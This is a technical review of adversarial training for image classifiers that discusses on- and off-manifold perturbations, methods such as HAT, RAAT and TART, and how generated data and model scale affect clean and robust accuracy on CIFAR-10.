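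Max-margin adversarial training (MMA) sets each image's perturbation budget according to its estimated distance from the decision boundary, and leaves misclassified images unperturbed. In the CIFAR-10 comparison that Wang, Ye and colleagues compiled, MMA has 85.50% clean accuracy and 37.20% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy is 2.6 points higher than that of their own PGD-trained network, and its robust accuracy is 9.5 points lower. A smaller uniform budget would probably have achieved the same clean gain with less loss of robustness, although the scores come from different papers and the networks are not identical.

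Yi and colleagues also vary the budget from example to example, but they base it on the perturbation's tangential component.

### Images near the decision boundary

Researchers disagree about whether adversarial training should give more weight to images near the decision boundary or perturb them less. Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT) gives these images more weight because they are the easiest to attack. MAIL does the same but measures closeness using the network's probabilities. MMA and friendly training instead use smaller perturbations for these images. Another argument for smaller perturbations is that an image close to another class may have no single label that warrants high confidence for every allowed perturbation, so a network can fit it only by memorising it.

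Wang, Ye and colleagues tested the two groups of images separately. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and called an image a boundary sample if the network classified it correctly but a perturbation of 0.8/255 could change the prediction. They then reduced the perturbations for boundary samples to 0.8/255 or to zero. This hardly changed robustness but did change clean accuracy, which was higher with a suitable small perturbation. When they reduced the perturbations for the other images instead, the network lost much of its robustness.

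They attribute this to a mismatch between the input and the network's internal representation. In their view, full-strength perturbations of boundary samples contain no pattern that the network can learn and only complicate the boundary. A simpler explanation may be that if a perturbation of 0.8/255 can make the network misclassify a test image, that image already counts as an error at 8/255. It can add to clean accuracy but not to robust accuracy, so giving up on making such images robust would barely lower robust accuracy. This would also explain why extra weight on boundary samples may be wasted, since it takes weight away from images on which the network could become robust.

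Their training method, RAAT, sets the perturbation budget for boundary samples to a tenth of the usual one. It also adds a consistency term to the loss. RAAT augments an image in two ways, attacks both versions and blends the results. The consistency term then penalizes the network if its output for the blend differs from the same blend of its outputs for the two unattacked versions. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, RAAT reached 83.69% clean accuracy and 47.94% under AutoAttack, compared with 82.92% and 46.74% for PGD training. RAAT therefore did better on both measures than this one PGD setting.

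An earlier method with a related consistency term but no special treatment of boundary samples reached 83.42% and 47.72%. RAAT beats it by about a quarter of a point on each measure, which is roughly the standard deviation between runs. Adding RAAT's changes to a stronger existing method with weight averaging raised clean accuracy from 82.09% to 82.76% and AutoAttack accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%. The improvement seems real but small, much less than the gap of more than ten points in clean accuracy that remains between these networks and ordinary ones.

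### Excessive margins

In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) find that adversarial training increases the margin, the distance from an image to the decision boundary, more than necessary along certain adversarial directions, and that this lowers clean accuracy.

Suppose an image is $3\varepsilon$ away from the nearest image of another class. A boundary between $\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$ from the first image leaves both robust. If training pushes the boundary out to $2.5\varepsilon$, the second image is only $0.5\varepsilon$ from it and is no longer robust. If the boundary moves beyond $3\varepsilon$, the second image is misclassified even without an attack. The PGD loss for the first image doesn't penalize this, because a larger margin never increases its worst-case loss. Only training images on the other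 side of the boundary can limit how far it moves, and in high dimension there may be none nearby.

Helper-based adversarial training (HAT) limits how far training pushes the decision boundary away from an image. For an image $x$ with adversarial perturbation $\delta$, it adds a helper example at $x + 2\delta$, labelled with the class that an ordinarily trained network assigns to $x+\delta$. That class is usually wrong for the original image. The network should therefore keep the original label at $x+\delta$ but change its answer by $x+2\delta$, so the boundary has to lie between the two.

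Wang, Ye and colleagues compiled results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, in which HAT has 59.19% clean accuracy and 23.75% accuracy under AutoAttack. Their own TRADES network has 55.39% and 24.51%. HAT's clean accuracy is 3.8 points higher and its robust accuracy 0.8 points lower, which is a better trade-off than a smaller perturbation budget usually gives, although the two networks come from different experiments.

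HAT's results are hard to reconcile with the claim that off-manifold examples lower clean accuracy just because they are off the manifold. A helper example has twice the perturbation of an adversarial example, so its normal component is also twice as large. If distance from the manifold were the problem, adding helper examples should lower clean accuracy further, but Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report that it rises. The label the network is trained to give at an off-manifold point seems to matter more than the point's distance from the manifold.

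### Three regimes of robustness

In *Which Models Have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) separately measure robustness along the manifold and away from it. They estimate the manifold's tangent space at an image, apply random perturbations confined to either the tangent or the normal directions, and compare how much each kind changes the network's output. They mainly aim to explain why the gradients of robust networks often resemble recognisable image features. They attribute this to networks being more robust off the manifold than on it, so that the gradient lies mostly along the manifold.

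"Which Models Have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients? An Explanation via Off-Manifold Robustness" distinguishes three regimes as training for robustness becomes stronger. In the weak regime, the network is still sensitive to off-manifold changes, and its gradients look like noise. In the Bayes-aligned regime, it largely ignores off-manifold changes but still responds to variation along the manifold, as the Bayes classifier would. In the excessive regime, it also stops responding to on-manifold variation, including variation that distinguishes the classes, so its accuracy falls and its gradients look less like image features.

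This suggests a different cause for the loss of clean accuracy. A norm budget applies in every direction, so raising it to suppress off-manifold sensitivity also trains the network to ignore larger changes along the manifold. Too large a budget would then lower clean accuracy through the part of each perturbation that lies along the manifold, even though most of the perturbation's length is normal to it.

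The regimes don't explain the whole loss of accuracy. In Hou and Liu's experiments, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 had already fallen by two points at a training budget of 1/255, and perturbations that small are unlikely to erase much meaningful variation between images. Srinivas and colleagues took their measurements with random perturbations, and a network can be robust to random off-manifold noise but still vulnerable to the few off-manifold directions that an attacker would choose.

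## Adversarial training that separates tangent and normal directions

If adversarial training lowers clean accuracy because of the off-manifold part of the perturbations, a method that treats the tangent and normal parts differently should recover some of the lost accuracy. Researchers have built such methods since 2018, first to improve clean accuracy when labels are scarce and later to make networks robust.

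### A separate penalty for each direction

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Tangent-Normal Adversarial Regularization for Semi-supervised Learning*, were after clean accuracy, not robustness. In semi-supervised learning, only a few of the training images have labels. An older method, virtual adversarial training, makes use of the others by penalising the network whenever a small perturbation changes its output. Like the TRADES penalty, this needs no labels. Yu and colleagues split the penalty in two:

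$$L = L_{\text{labelled}} + \alpha_1 R_{\text{tangent}} + \alpha_2 R_{\text{normal}} + \alpha_3 R_{\text{entropy}},$$

$$R_{\text{tangent}}(x) = \max_{\lVert r\rVert_2\le\varepsilon,\; r\in T_x} D\big(p(x),\,p(x+r)\big).$$

$D$ measures the difference between two lists of class probabilities, and $T_x$ is the tangent space at $x$, which comes from the decoder of a generative model. $R_{\text{normal}}$ is the same except that $r$ must be perpendicular to $T_x$. The entropy term rewards confident answers.

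To find the worst $r$, Yu and colleagues use a second-order approximation of $D$. Both $D$ and its gradient are zero at $r = 0$, where $D$ has its minimum, so for small $r$ it is approximately $\tfrac12 r^\top H r$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The most harmful direction is then the leading eigenvector of $H$, and they get a good approximation of it by repeatedly multiplying a vector by $H$ and rescaling the result. For the tangent penalty, they search over changes to the latent code. The normal penalty is harder because keeping $r$ perpendicular to every tangent direction takes a lot of computation. They only discourage overlap with the single worst tangent direction, so their "normal" perturbation can still move along all the other tangent directions.

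The table gives classification errors in per cent, with a variational autoencoder as the generative model.

| Training | Fashion-MNIST, 100 labels | Fashion-MNIST, 1,000 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual adversarial training | 27.69 | 14.51 | 4.28 | 13.15 |
| Tangent penalty only | 26.45 | 14.02 | 5.62 | 13.87 |
| Normal penalty only | 27.83 | 15.44 | 4.05 | 15.91 |
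| Both penalties | 23.35 | 12.86 | 3.80 | 12.06 |

The tangent penalty alone did better than the normal penalty alone on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, but worse on SVHN. Adding the normal penalty to the tangent one reduced the error in every comparison, by 1.8 points on CIFAR-10. Training against normal perturbations therefore doesn't always reduce clean accuracy. It may well help mainly when labels are scarce, and Tsipras and colleagues saw ordinary adversarial training help under the same condition. Yu and colleagues report no accuracies under attack, so their results don't show how either penalty affects robustness.

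The benefit depended on how well they knew the manifold. On an artificial dataset of two rings with three labelled points each, virtual adversarial training had an error of 23.80%. Adding the two penalties cut this to 12.45% with an autoencoder's estimate of the rings and to 9.90% with the true rings. (With the true rings and the entropy term, the error was zero.)

### Attacking pixels and latent codes together

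Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, train on two adversarial examples for each image, one from a pixel attack and one from a latent attack. They wanted data with an exactly known manifold, so they trained StyleGAN on ImageNet photographs from ten broad classes. They then replaced each photograph with the closest image they could get the generator to produce, judging closeness by a mixture of perceptual similarity and pixel difference. This gave 69,480 training images and 7,200 test images, all of the form $g(w_i)$, where $g$ is the generator and $w_i$ a latent code. The training objective is

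$$\min_\theta \sum_i \Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(\theta,\, g(w_i)+\delta,\, y_i\big) + \max_{\lVert\lambda\rVert_\infty\le\eta} L\big(\theta,\, g(w_i+\lambda),\, y_i\big)\Big],$$

with a pixel budget $\varepsilon$ of 4/255 and a latent budget $\eta$ of 0.02. The table shows accuracies in per cent on the generator's versions of the test images and on the original photographs.

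| Training | Clean, generated | PGD, generated | Clean, originals | PGD, originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72 | 0.00 | 67.21 | 0.00 |
| Pixel attack | 73.31 | 38.88 | 71.08 | 37.32 |
| Latent attack | 78.10 | 0.25 | 73.88 | 0.35 |
| Both attacks | 77.96 | 37.86 | 74.72 | 34.63 |

The ImageNet figures that Xiao and colleagues published for joint latent and pixel training are almost identical to these. Both sets probably come from the same experiment, so one does not independently confirm the other.

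Training on both attacks also helped against attacks that none of the networks had trained on. Compared with training on the pixel attack alone, it raised accuracy on the generated images from 19.76% to 31.78% under an attack that adds fog, and from 41.98% to 51.36% under an ℓ2 attack.

Adding the pixel attack to latent training lowered clean accuracy on the generated images by 0.14 points, or about ten test images, and raised it on the originals by 0.84 points. This suggests that off-manifold examples are not harmful in themselves, although half of the loss still came from images on the manifold, which may have offset any damage. With the TRADES loss, adding the latent attack looks much more like trading robustness for clean accuracy. Clean accuracy rose from 69.88% to 73.17%, and accuracy under PGD fell from 46.06% to 42.57%.

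The ordinary network was 7.5 points less accurate on the original photographs than on the generated images, but the gap was only 2.2 points for the network trained on the pixel attack. A plausible reason is that the ordinary network relied on fine patterns particular to StyleGAN's output. Lin and colleagues don't report results for a network trained on the photographs, so the 74.72% from dual training can't be compared with ordinary training on them.

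### Choosing which images to attack

In tangent direction guided adversarial training (TART), Yi and colleagues keep the ordinary pixel attack and use the tangent space to decide which attacked images to train on. Before training the classifier, TART estimates 128 tangent directions at every CIFAR-10 training image by decoding slightly varied latent codes, as in their angle measurements. Each training step then runs PGD at full strength on a whole batch and computes the length of each perturbation's tangential component. The loss uses the attacked versions of images whose tangential components are at or above the batch's median, and the clean versions of the rest. If four images have tangential components of 0.25, 0.31, 0.36 and 0.50, the median is 0.335, so the network trains on the clean versions of the first two images and the attacked versions of the last two.

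TART never has to rerun an attack because it uses only two budgets, zero and the maximum, but it must store a tangent space for every training image. The full projection matrix has about 9.4 million entries per image, so Yi and colleagues instead store two narrower matrices whose product is the full one, which takes a twelfth of the space. At four bytes per number, that is still about 157 GB for the 50,000 training images. Flipping or cropping an image would also make its stored directions invalid, so TART trains without data augmentation.

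In 2018, Yu and colleagues ran adversarial searches along tangent directions for semi-supervised learning. Yi and colleagues' description of TART as the first framework to bring tangent directions into adversarial learning is therefore true only if semi-supervised work is excluded.

The rule is meant to avoid examples with large normal components, but it ranks images by their tangential components, and the two rankings needn't agree. They would agree if all perturbations had the same total length, but even then the normal components would hardly differ. Yi and colleagues' measured averages (an angle of 74° and a tangential component of 0.34) imply a total length of about 1.2. At that length, a tangential component of 0.25 goes with a normal component of 1.17, and a tangential component of 0.43 with one of 1.12. The attacked images that TART keeps are therefore nearly as far off the manifold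 as the ones it discards. The off-manifold content of a batch falls almost entirely because half of its images are clean.

### The total-variation bound

The theoretical argument for TART compares a classifier's average loss on two distributions, the clean data $\mathcal P$ and the training examples $\mathcal Q$. Yi and colleagues prove that for any classifier $f$,

$$|R_{\mathcal P}(f) - R_{\mathcal Q}(f)| \le 4\,\mathrm{TV}(\mathcal P, \mathcal Q).$$

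TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one set of inputs. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Yi and colleagues conclude that training examples should resemble clean data and so should not have large normal components.

The second step doesn't follow, because total variation measures how much two distributions overlap, not how far apart they are. Suppose the data lie exactly on a thin surface and every adversarial example lies off it. The surface then has probability 1 under the clean distribution and 0 under the adversarial one, so the total variation is 1 however close the examples are to the surface. Noise around the surface makes total variation sensitive to distance, but only at short range. For Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, shifting the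 distribution by $\sigma$ gives a total variation of 0.38, and a shift of $4\sigma$ already gives 0.95.

The bound is also the same for TART's choice of images as for any other. If half the training examples are clean and half are off the surface, the total variation is ½, whether the attacked half has the largest tangential components, has the smallest, or is picked at random. The bound is then 2, but two error rates can never differ by more than 1. Even a tight bound would apply only to one fixed classifier, whereas the dispute is about which classifier training produces.

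### The hemisphere and the circles

Better support comes from an experiment on a known manifold, where the exact tangent directions are available at every point. Yi and colleagues sampled points from a unit hemisphere, divided it evenly into 4, 8 or 16 regions to serve as classes, and placed it in a space of 100, 200 or 400 dimensions. They compared TART with a reversed rule, training in both cases only on the quarter of points with the largest tangential components and the quarter with the smallest. TART used adversarial examples for the points with the largest components and clean examples for those with the smallest, and the reversed rule did the opposite.

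TART had higher average clean and robust accuracy than the reversed rule in all 18 settings. With 100 dimensions, four classes and a budget of 0.03, clean accuracy was 95.3% for TART and 91.9% for the reversed rule, and robust accuracy was 63.1% and 57.5%. Some differences were tiny. With 400 dimensions, four classes and a budget of 0.01, clean accuracy was 97.8% and 97.6%, although TART's robust accuracy was still almost 14 points higher.

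Both rules attack the same number of points, so the share of clean data can't explain the difference. The result shows that the choice of points matters, but it is less clear that the normal component is the reason. On a surface divided into class regions, points near a border are closer to another class, measured along the surface, than points in the middle of a region. Large tangential components probably mark points near borders. If so, TART attacks border points while the reversed rule attacks interior ones, which alone could produce the gap. The experiment also has no random rule, so TART might be better than random selection, or it might be no better than random and the reversed rule worse.

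The largest budgets are also a problem because they let an attack move points far along the surface. In 400 dimensions, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 allows a shift of nearly 0.5 if the hemisphere's three axes are spread over all the coordinates. A square region covering a sixteenth of the hemisphere is about 0.63 across, so every point in it is within about 0.31 of a border. The attack can move any of these points towards another class's region, so the robust accuracies of 4.4% and 4.0% in that setting are weak evidence about either rule.

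Yi and colleagues also use a three-dimensional example from Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's work on excessive margins. Two classes lie on noisy concentric circles parallel to the $x_1x_2$-plane, at different heights $x_3$, so the height separates them perfectly.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 56% |
| PGD | 92% | 77% |
| TART | 96% | 79% |

After PGD training, the margin in the $x_3$ direction was unbounded, meaning that a point could move any distance up or down without crossing the decision boundary. The network had therefore stopped using the one coordinate that separates the classes perfectly. TART kept this margin finite and recovered half of the lost accuracy. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) also names excess margin along adversarial directions as a possible cause of lost clean accuracy.

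Height is a normal direction because both circles are horizontal, but it is also highly informative about the label. The drop in clean accuracy is the kind that Tsipras and colleagues describe, in which a model becomes robust by giving up a predictive but fragile signal. If the normal direction had contained no information about the class, training on attacks of any size along it would not have reduced clean accuracy. The example shows that training on normal perturbations can be harmful, and that the harm comes from the label information in those directions.

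### Results on photographs

On CIFAR-10, Yi and colleagues trained WideResNet-32-10, a large image classifier, for 100 epochs with a budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over three runs for the main methods, and includes variants from the paper's appendices. TART-75 attacks the three quarters of each batch with the largest tangential components, and the proportional variant sets each image's budget in proportion to its tangential component.

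| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.72 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD, all images attacked | 81.53 | 37.06 | 35.89 |
| TART-75 | 82.14 | 37.99 | 36.79 |
| TART | 83.47 | 37.72 | 36.58 |
| TART with a 64-number code | 83.13 | 37.21 | 35.85 |
| Proportional budgets | 83.38 | 37.30 | 36.08 |

TART raised clean accuracy by 1.94 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.69 points. The clean gain is about a fifth of the gap between PGD training and ordinary training, and both gains are several times the standard deviation between runs. With the smaller autoencoder, TART achieved most of the gain in clean accuracy but no gain under AutoAttack. Combining TART with other defences had similar effects. With GAIRAT, for example, clean accuracy rose from 81.37% to 83.14% and AutoAttack accuracy from 36.03% to 36.26%.

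On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, they trained a VGG-16 with a budget of 0.01. Clean accuracy rose from 49.94% to 53.19%, closing just over half of the gap to ordinary training (55.97%). Accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 25.34% to 25.11%.

Yi and colleagues report that TART takes 1.24 times as long to train as PGD training (about 507 seconds per epoch against 406). The extra time is modest, but TART has to attack every image before it can select which attacks to discard. Attacking a random half of each batch would need only half as many attacks as PGD training.

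### What else could explain the gain

TART changes two things at once. It leaves half of the images clean, and it uses the tangential component to choose them. Clean images in the batch tend to raise clean accuracy whatever the rule for choosing them, as they do in a mixed loss. (*Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that the gradients of the clean and adversarial losses can conflict, so that any fixed weighting gives a worse balance than necessary.)

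The appendix results fit this simpler explanation. As the share of attacked images falls from 100% to 75% to 50%, clean accuracy rises from 81.53% to 82.14% to 83.47%. TART's gain of 1.94 points is also close to the 1.95-point gain in clean accuracy that Wang, Mo and colleagues got on the same architecture by giving equal weight to clean and attacked images.

The change in robustness is harder to explain this way. In that comparison, equal weighting lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 1.3 points, whereas TART raised it by 0.69. This difference of about two points is most likely what the tangent rule contributes on photographs, if it contributes anything. But the experiments differ because Wang, Mo and colleagues' loss includes both a clean and an attacked version of every image, while TART uses one or the other.

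The decisive control would be to attack a random half of each batch and keep everything else unchanged. Yi and colleagues report neither this control nor the reversed rule on CIFAR-10 or Tiny ImageNet, though the reversed rule needs no code beyond what they wrote for the hemisphere. Their appendices vary the code length, the share of examples attacked and the form of the budget, but always assign larger perturbations to larger tangential components.

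Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, ran the closest thing to a random control on photographs. They attacked a quarter of each batch, chosen either at random or by a rule that favours images with a small margin, meaning that the correct class scores only slightly higher than its nearest rival. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18 in per cent.

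| Training | Clean | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.27 | 11.55 |
| PGD, all images attacked | 78.73 | 38.02 |
| Random quarter attacked | 71.28 | 30.23 |
| Small-margin quarter attacked | 79.32 | 40.25 |

Random selection lowered both accuracies, which supports Yi and colleagues, but the result may be unreliable. The loss adds the average over the attacked quarter to a weighted average over the whole clean batch, so each attacked image counts four times as much as it would in a plain average. Over many batches, random selection should therefore behave like a noisy mixture of clean and adversarial training, and it is odd that its clean accuracy was 7 points lower than when every image was attacked. The ordinary network's 11.55% accuracy under attack is also suspicious, because other groups find close to zero at the same attack budget. Ye and colleagues don't report how much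 their results varied between runs.

The small-margin result is more interesting because the rule uses no information about the data manifold, yet it improved on full PGD training in both columns, as TART did on CIFAR-10. Other rules that don't use the manifold have had similar success. *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?* (2023) restricts adversarial training to the images that a simple attack finds easiest to fool, and reports comparable robustness in half to less than a third of the time. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (Asante, Tetteh and colleagues, 2026) chooses the images for which an augmentation such as a flip or a small shift changes the network's scores most, relative to the change in the pixels. It attacks only 20–30% of each batch and reports robust accuracy at least as high as that of competing methods.

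TART may therefore work because its tangential component is correlated with something else that makes an image worth attacking, such as closeness to another class. Or it may work because it avoids attacking certain images. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) finds that some images do more harm than good in adversarial training. It counts an image as hard if networks often misclassify it during training. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, removing the hardest images once the learning rate had dropped improved robustness. If small tangential components are common among hard images, TART would be keeping the network from training on attacks on them. Yi and colleagues could check both possibilities by reporting the margin and difficulty of the images in each half.

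Training without augmentation makes this more likely to matter. Robust accuracy tends to fall late in training as the network memorises its adversarial examples, and without flips and crops the network sees the same 50,000 images every epoch. Leaving half of each batch clean gives it less to memorise, which could raise robust accuracy even if the geometry contributes nothing. The baseline is also weak. In Wang, Mo and colleagues' experiments, PGD training of the same architecture reached 87.32% clean accuracy and 46.11% under AutoAttack, compared with TART's 83.47% and 36.58%. The two setups may differ in other ways, but a gain of 0.69 points over a baseline some ten points low might disappear with ordinary augmentation.

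One could also replace the autoencoder's 128 directions in TART with 128 random smooth patterns, leaving the rest of the method unchanged. If the gains stayed the same, they would come from selecting images with smooth perturbations and would not depend on the data manifold.

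## More data, generated images and larger models

A robust classifier must give the right answer throughout a full-dimensional region around the data. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that balls around the training points cover very little of this region, so we would expect adversarial training to need more examples than ordinary training. If clean accuracy drops because there are too few examples, adding images should reduce the drop, even though the attacks still push training examples just as far off the manifold.

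### How many more examples robustness needs

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) calculates how much more data robust generalization needs for two classes with Gaussian noise. The label $y$ is +1 or −1, and the input is $y\theta^*$ plus independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ coordinates.

Suppose $d$ is 10,000, every coordinate of $\theta^*$ is +1 or −1, and $\sigma$ is 5. A simple learner multiplies each training input by its label and uses the average as the weights of a linear classifier. With one training example, the noise in each weight is five times as large as the true value. On a new clean input, the 10,000 errors nearly cancel, and the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time. But an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.4 lowers the margin by 0.4 times the sum of the absolute weights, and the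 errors add up in that sum. The average clean margin is 10,000 and the attack removes about 16,300, so robust accuracy is about 1%. With ten examples, the weights are less noisy, the attack removes only about 6,000, and robust accuracy exceeds 99.9%.

If $\theta^*$ has length $\sqrt d$ and $\sigma$ is at most a small multiple of $d^{1/4}$, one example is enough for a clean error of 1%, but a robust error of 1% takes on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples unless the budget $\varepsilon$ is tiny. Schmidt and colleagues also prove that no learning algorithm can do much better when $\sigma$ is of order $d^{1/4}$. With fewer than a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, any algorithm's expected robust error is about one half, no better than always giving the same answer.

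This model has noise in every direction, so the data fill the whole input space and no perturbation leaves the manifold. Robust learning can therefore need more data even without off-manifold examples.

In a second model, off-manifold perturbations are easy to handle. Every coordinate is +1 or −1 and is slightly more likely than not to match the pattern of its class. Any small perturbation produces a point that cannot occur in the data, but rounding each coordinate to the nearer of the two values undoes any change smaller than 1. With this rounding step, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, while linear classifiers without it need many more to become robust. Schmidt and colleagues found that a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness on MNIST, where the digits are nearly black and white, but photographs have no such simple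 rule.

On FONTS, a dataset of drawn letters, Stutz and colleagues found that adversarial training needed about 1.5 to 2 times as many images to match the clean accuracy of ordinary training. The adversarial examples still left the manifold almost at right angles, so their distance from the manifold didn't prevent adversarial training from reaching that accuracy. But ordinary training would also improve with the extra images, so the comparison doesn't show that the accuracy gap closes when both methods have the same data.

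*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) reports that more training data can either raise or lower a robust model's clean accuracy. In some cases, accuracy rises, dips and rises again as the training set grows.

### Unlabelled photographs

Much of the extra data doesn't need labels. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) divide robust risk much as Zhang and colleagues did for TRADES. They point out that the part measuring stability under perturbations doesn't involve the true label, so a network can learn stability from unlabelled images.

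Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, put this into practice with robust self-training, in which an ordinary network labels the extra images. They used a classifier to pick 500,000 suitable images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. They then trained a WideResNet-28-10 on these and the CIFAR-10 images with the TRADES loss. It reached 89.7% clean accuracy and 62.5% under the strongest attack they tried. RobustBench lists it at 59.53% under AutoAttack. Both clean and AutoAttack accuracy are higher than for the original TRADES network, which is somewhat larger and had no extra images (84.92% clean and 53.08% under AutoAttack).

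Labels on the extra images contributed little. Carmon and colleagues removed the labels from 531,000 extra SVHN images and found that restoring them raised accuracy by at most one percentage point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) found that unlabelled CIFAR-10 images gave over 95% of the improvement from the same number of labelled ones.

Irrelevant images are more of a problem. In the Gaussian model, if only a fraction $\alpha$ of the unlabelled data is relevant, self-training needs $1/\alpha$ times as many relevant examples as it would if all the data were relevant. If half of the examples are irrelevant, it needs twice as many relevant examples and four times as many overall.

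### Images from a diffusion model

In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) replaced the extra photographs with generated ones. Their diffusion model, EDM, was trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. It takes a class as input, so every generated image comes with a label. They trained the classifier with the TRADES loss on batches that mixed real and generated images. They kept the number of training steps the same regardless of the number of images, so a larger set meant fewer repetitions.

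The table gives their results for WideResNet-28-10 as percentages. The best epoch is the one with the highest accuracy under PGD on held-out images.

| Generated images | Highest clean accuracy | AutoAttack, best epoch | AutoAttack, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.55 | 54.37 | 45.29 |
| 100,000 | 88.20 | 58.85 | 53.42 |
| 500,000 | 90.76 | 62.76 | 62.77 |
| 1 million | 91.13 | 63.35 | 63.50 |
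| 50 million | 91.24 | 64.53 | 64.51 |

Without generated images, the network memorised its adversarial examples late in training and lost nine points of robust accuracy. Adding 500,000 or more generated images eliminated that loss. Clean accuracy rose by almost seven points in total, although the perturbation budget and loss function did not change. Most of the gain came from the first 500,000 images, probably because the network was too small to use the rest. A larger network, WideResNet-70-16, reached 93.25% clean accuracy and 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack with 50 million generated images and longer training.

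The generator was trained only on the classifier's own training images, so these gains must come from useful assumptions built into the generator about how images vary between those examples, not from new photographs. On Tiny ImageNet, new photographs made a large difference. A generator trained only on that dataset raised clean accuracy from 51.56% to 53.62% and AutoAttack accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40%, while one trained on all of ImageNet raised them to 65.19% and 31.30%.

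### When the generated images are poor

Diffusion models produce worse images when they take fewer denoising steps. Wang, Pang and colleagues measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. A classifier trained with one million images made in 20 steps (FID 1.82) reached 91.12% clean accuracy and 63.35% under AutoAttack. With images made in five steps (FID 35.54), these figures fell to 88.92% and 57.78%.

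Many of the five-step images probably lie off the data manifold, and the attack then moves them further from it. Training on them still raised clean accuracy by 4.4 points and robust accuracy by 3.4 points compared with using no generated images. Training on off-manifold points therefore doesn't always lower clean accuracy, at least when the points still resemble their class. FID is only a rough guide to how far images lie from the manifold, because it also rises when the generator produces realistic images but leaves out some kinds.

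Correct labels may matter more than small differences in image quality. When the generator didn't take a class as input, a separate classifier had to label its images. Training on these images gave 89.76% clean accuracy, compared with 90.96% for class-conditional images, even though the class-conditional images had a worse FID (2.48 versus 1.96).

### Scaling laws

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness depends on model size, data and image quality together. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images from seven generators of different quality. They then fitted the loss on attacked test images with the formula

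$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data. $B$ and $E$ depend on the FID of the images, and the other letters are fitted constants.

With good images, the best way to use more computing power is to enlarge the model and the dataset at about the same rate. Extra data is worth less when the images are poor. In a simpler fit, the best dataset for a hundred times as much computing power was about seven times as large with good images (FID 1.76), but only 3.5 times as large with poor ones (FID 35.54). The networks also began to overfit sooner on poor images.

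By this measure, the WideResNet-70-16 of Wang, Pang and colleagues was too large for its training data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with less than a third of the parameters on more images, and it reached 93.11% clean accuracy and 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack. Their best network, a WideResNet-94-16, was trained on 500 million samples drawn from 300 million distinct generated images and the original CIFAR-10 images. It reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack.

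They also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect generated images and unlimited computing power. They estimate that people perform at about the same level. Matching human performance would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations, while their best network took more than $10^{21}$.

The ceiling is less certain than the advice on model size because it depends on which formula is used. Two of the formulas include a minimum loss, which is 0.56 in one and 0.55 in the other for images with an FID of 1.76. The third, simpler formula has no minimum and predicts a loss of 0.50 at $10^{25}$ operations, below both of those minimums. The experiments used far less computation than that, so they can't show which formula is right.

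### The leading results

In April 2026, the WideResNet-94-16 ranked first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. A version with an extra operation that suppresses small variations in its internal features has a higher accuracy under AutoAttack, 75.28%, but an attack adapted to that operation reduces it to 73.10%.

A vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate to each other, has done better but isn't on the list. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a large one, ViT-L/2, for 10,000 epochs with the 50 million images from Wang, Pang and colleagues. The table compares its accuracies, in per cent, with those of the earlier CIFAR-10 networks.

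| Work | Network | Extra images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| Zhang and colleagues (TRADES) | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.92 | 53.08 |
| Carmon and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | 500,000 unlabelled | 89.69 | 59.53 |
| Wang, Pang and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.68 | 73.71 |
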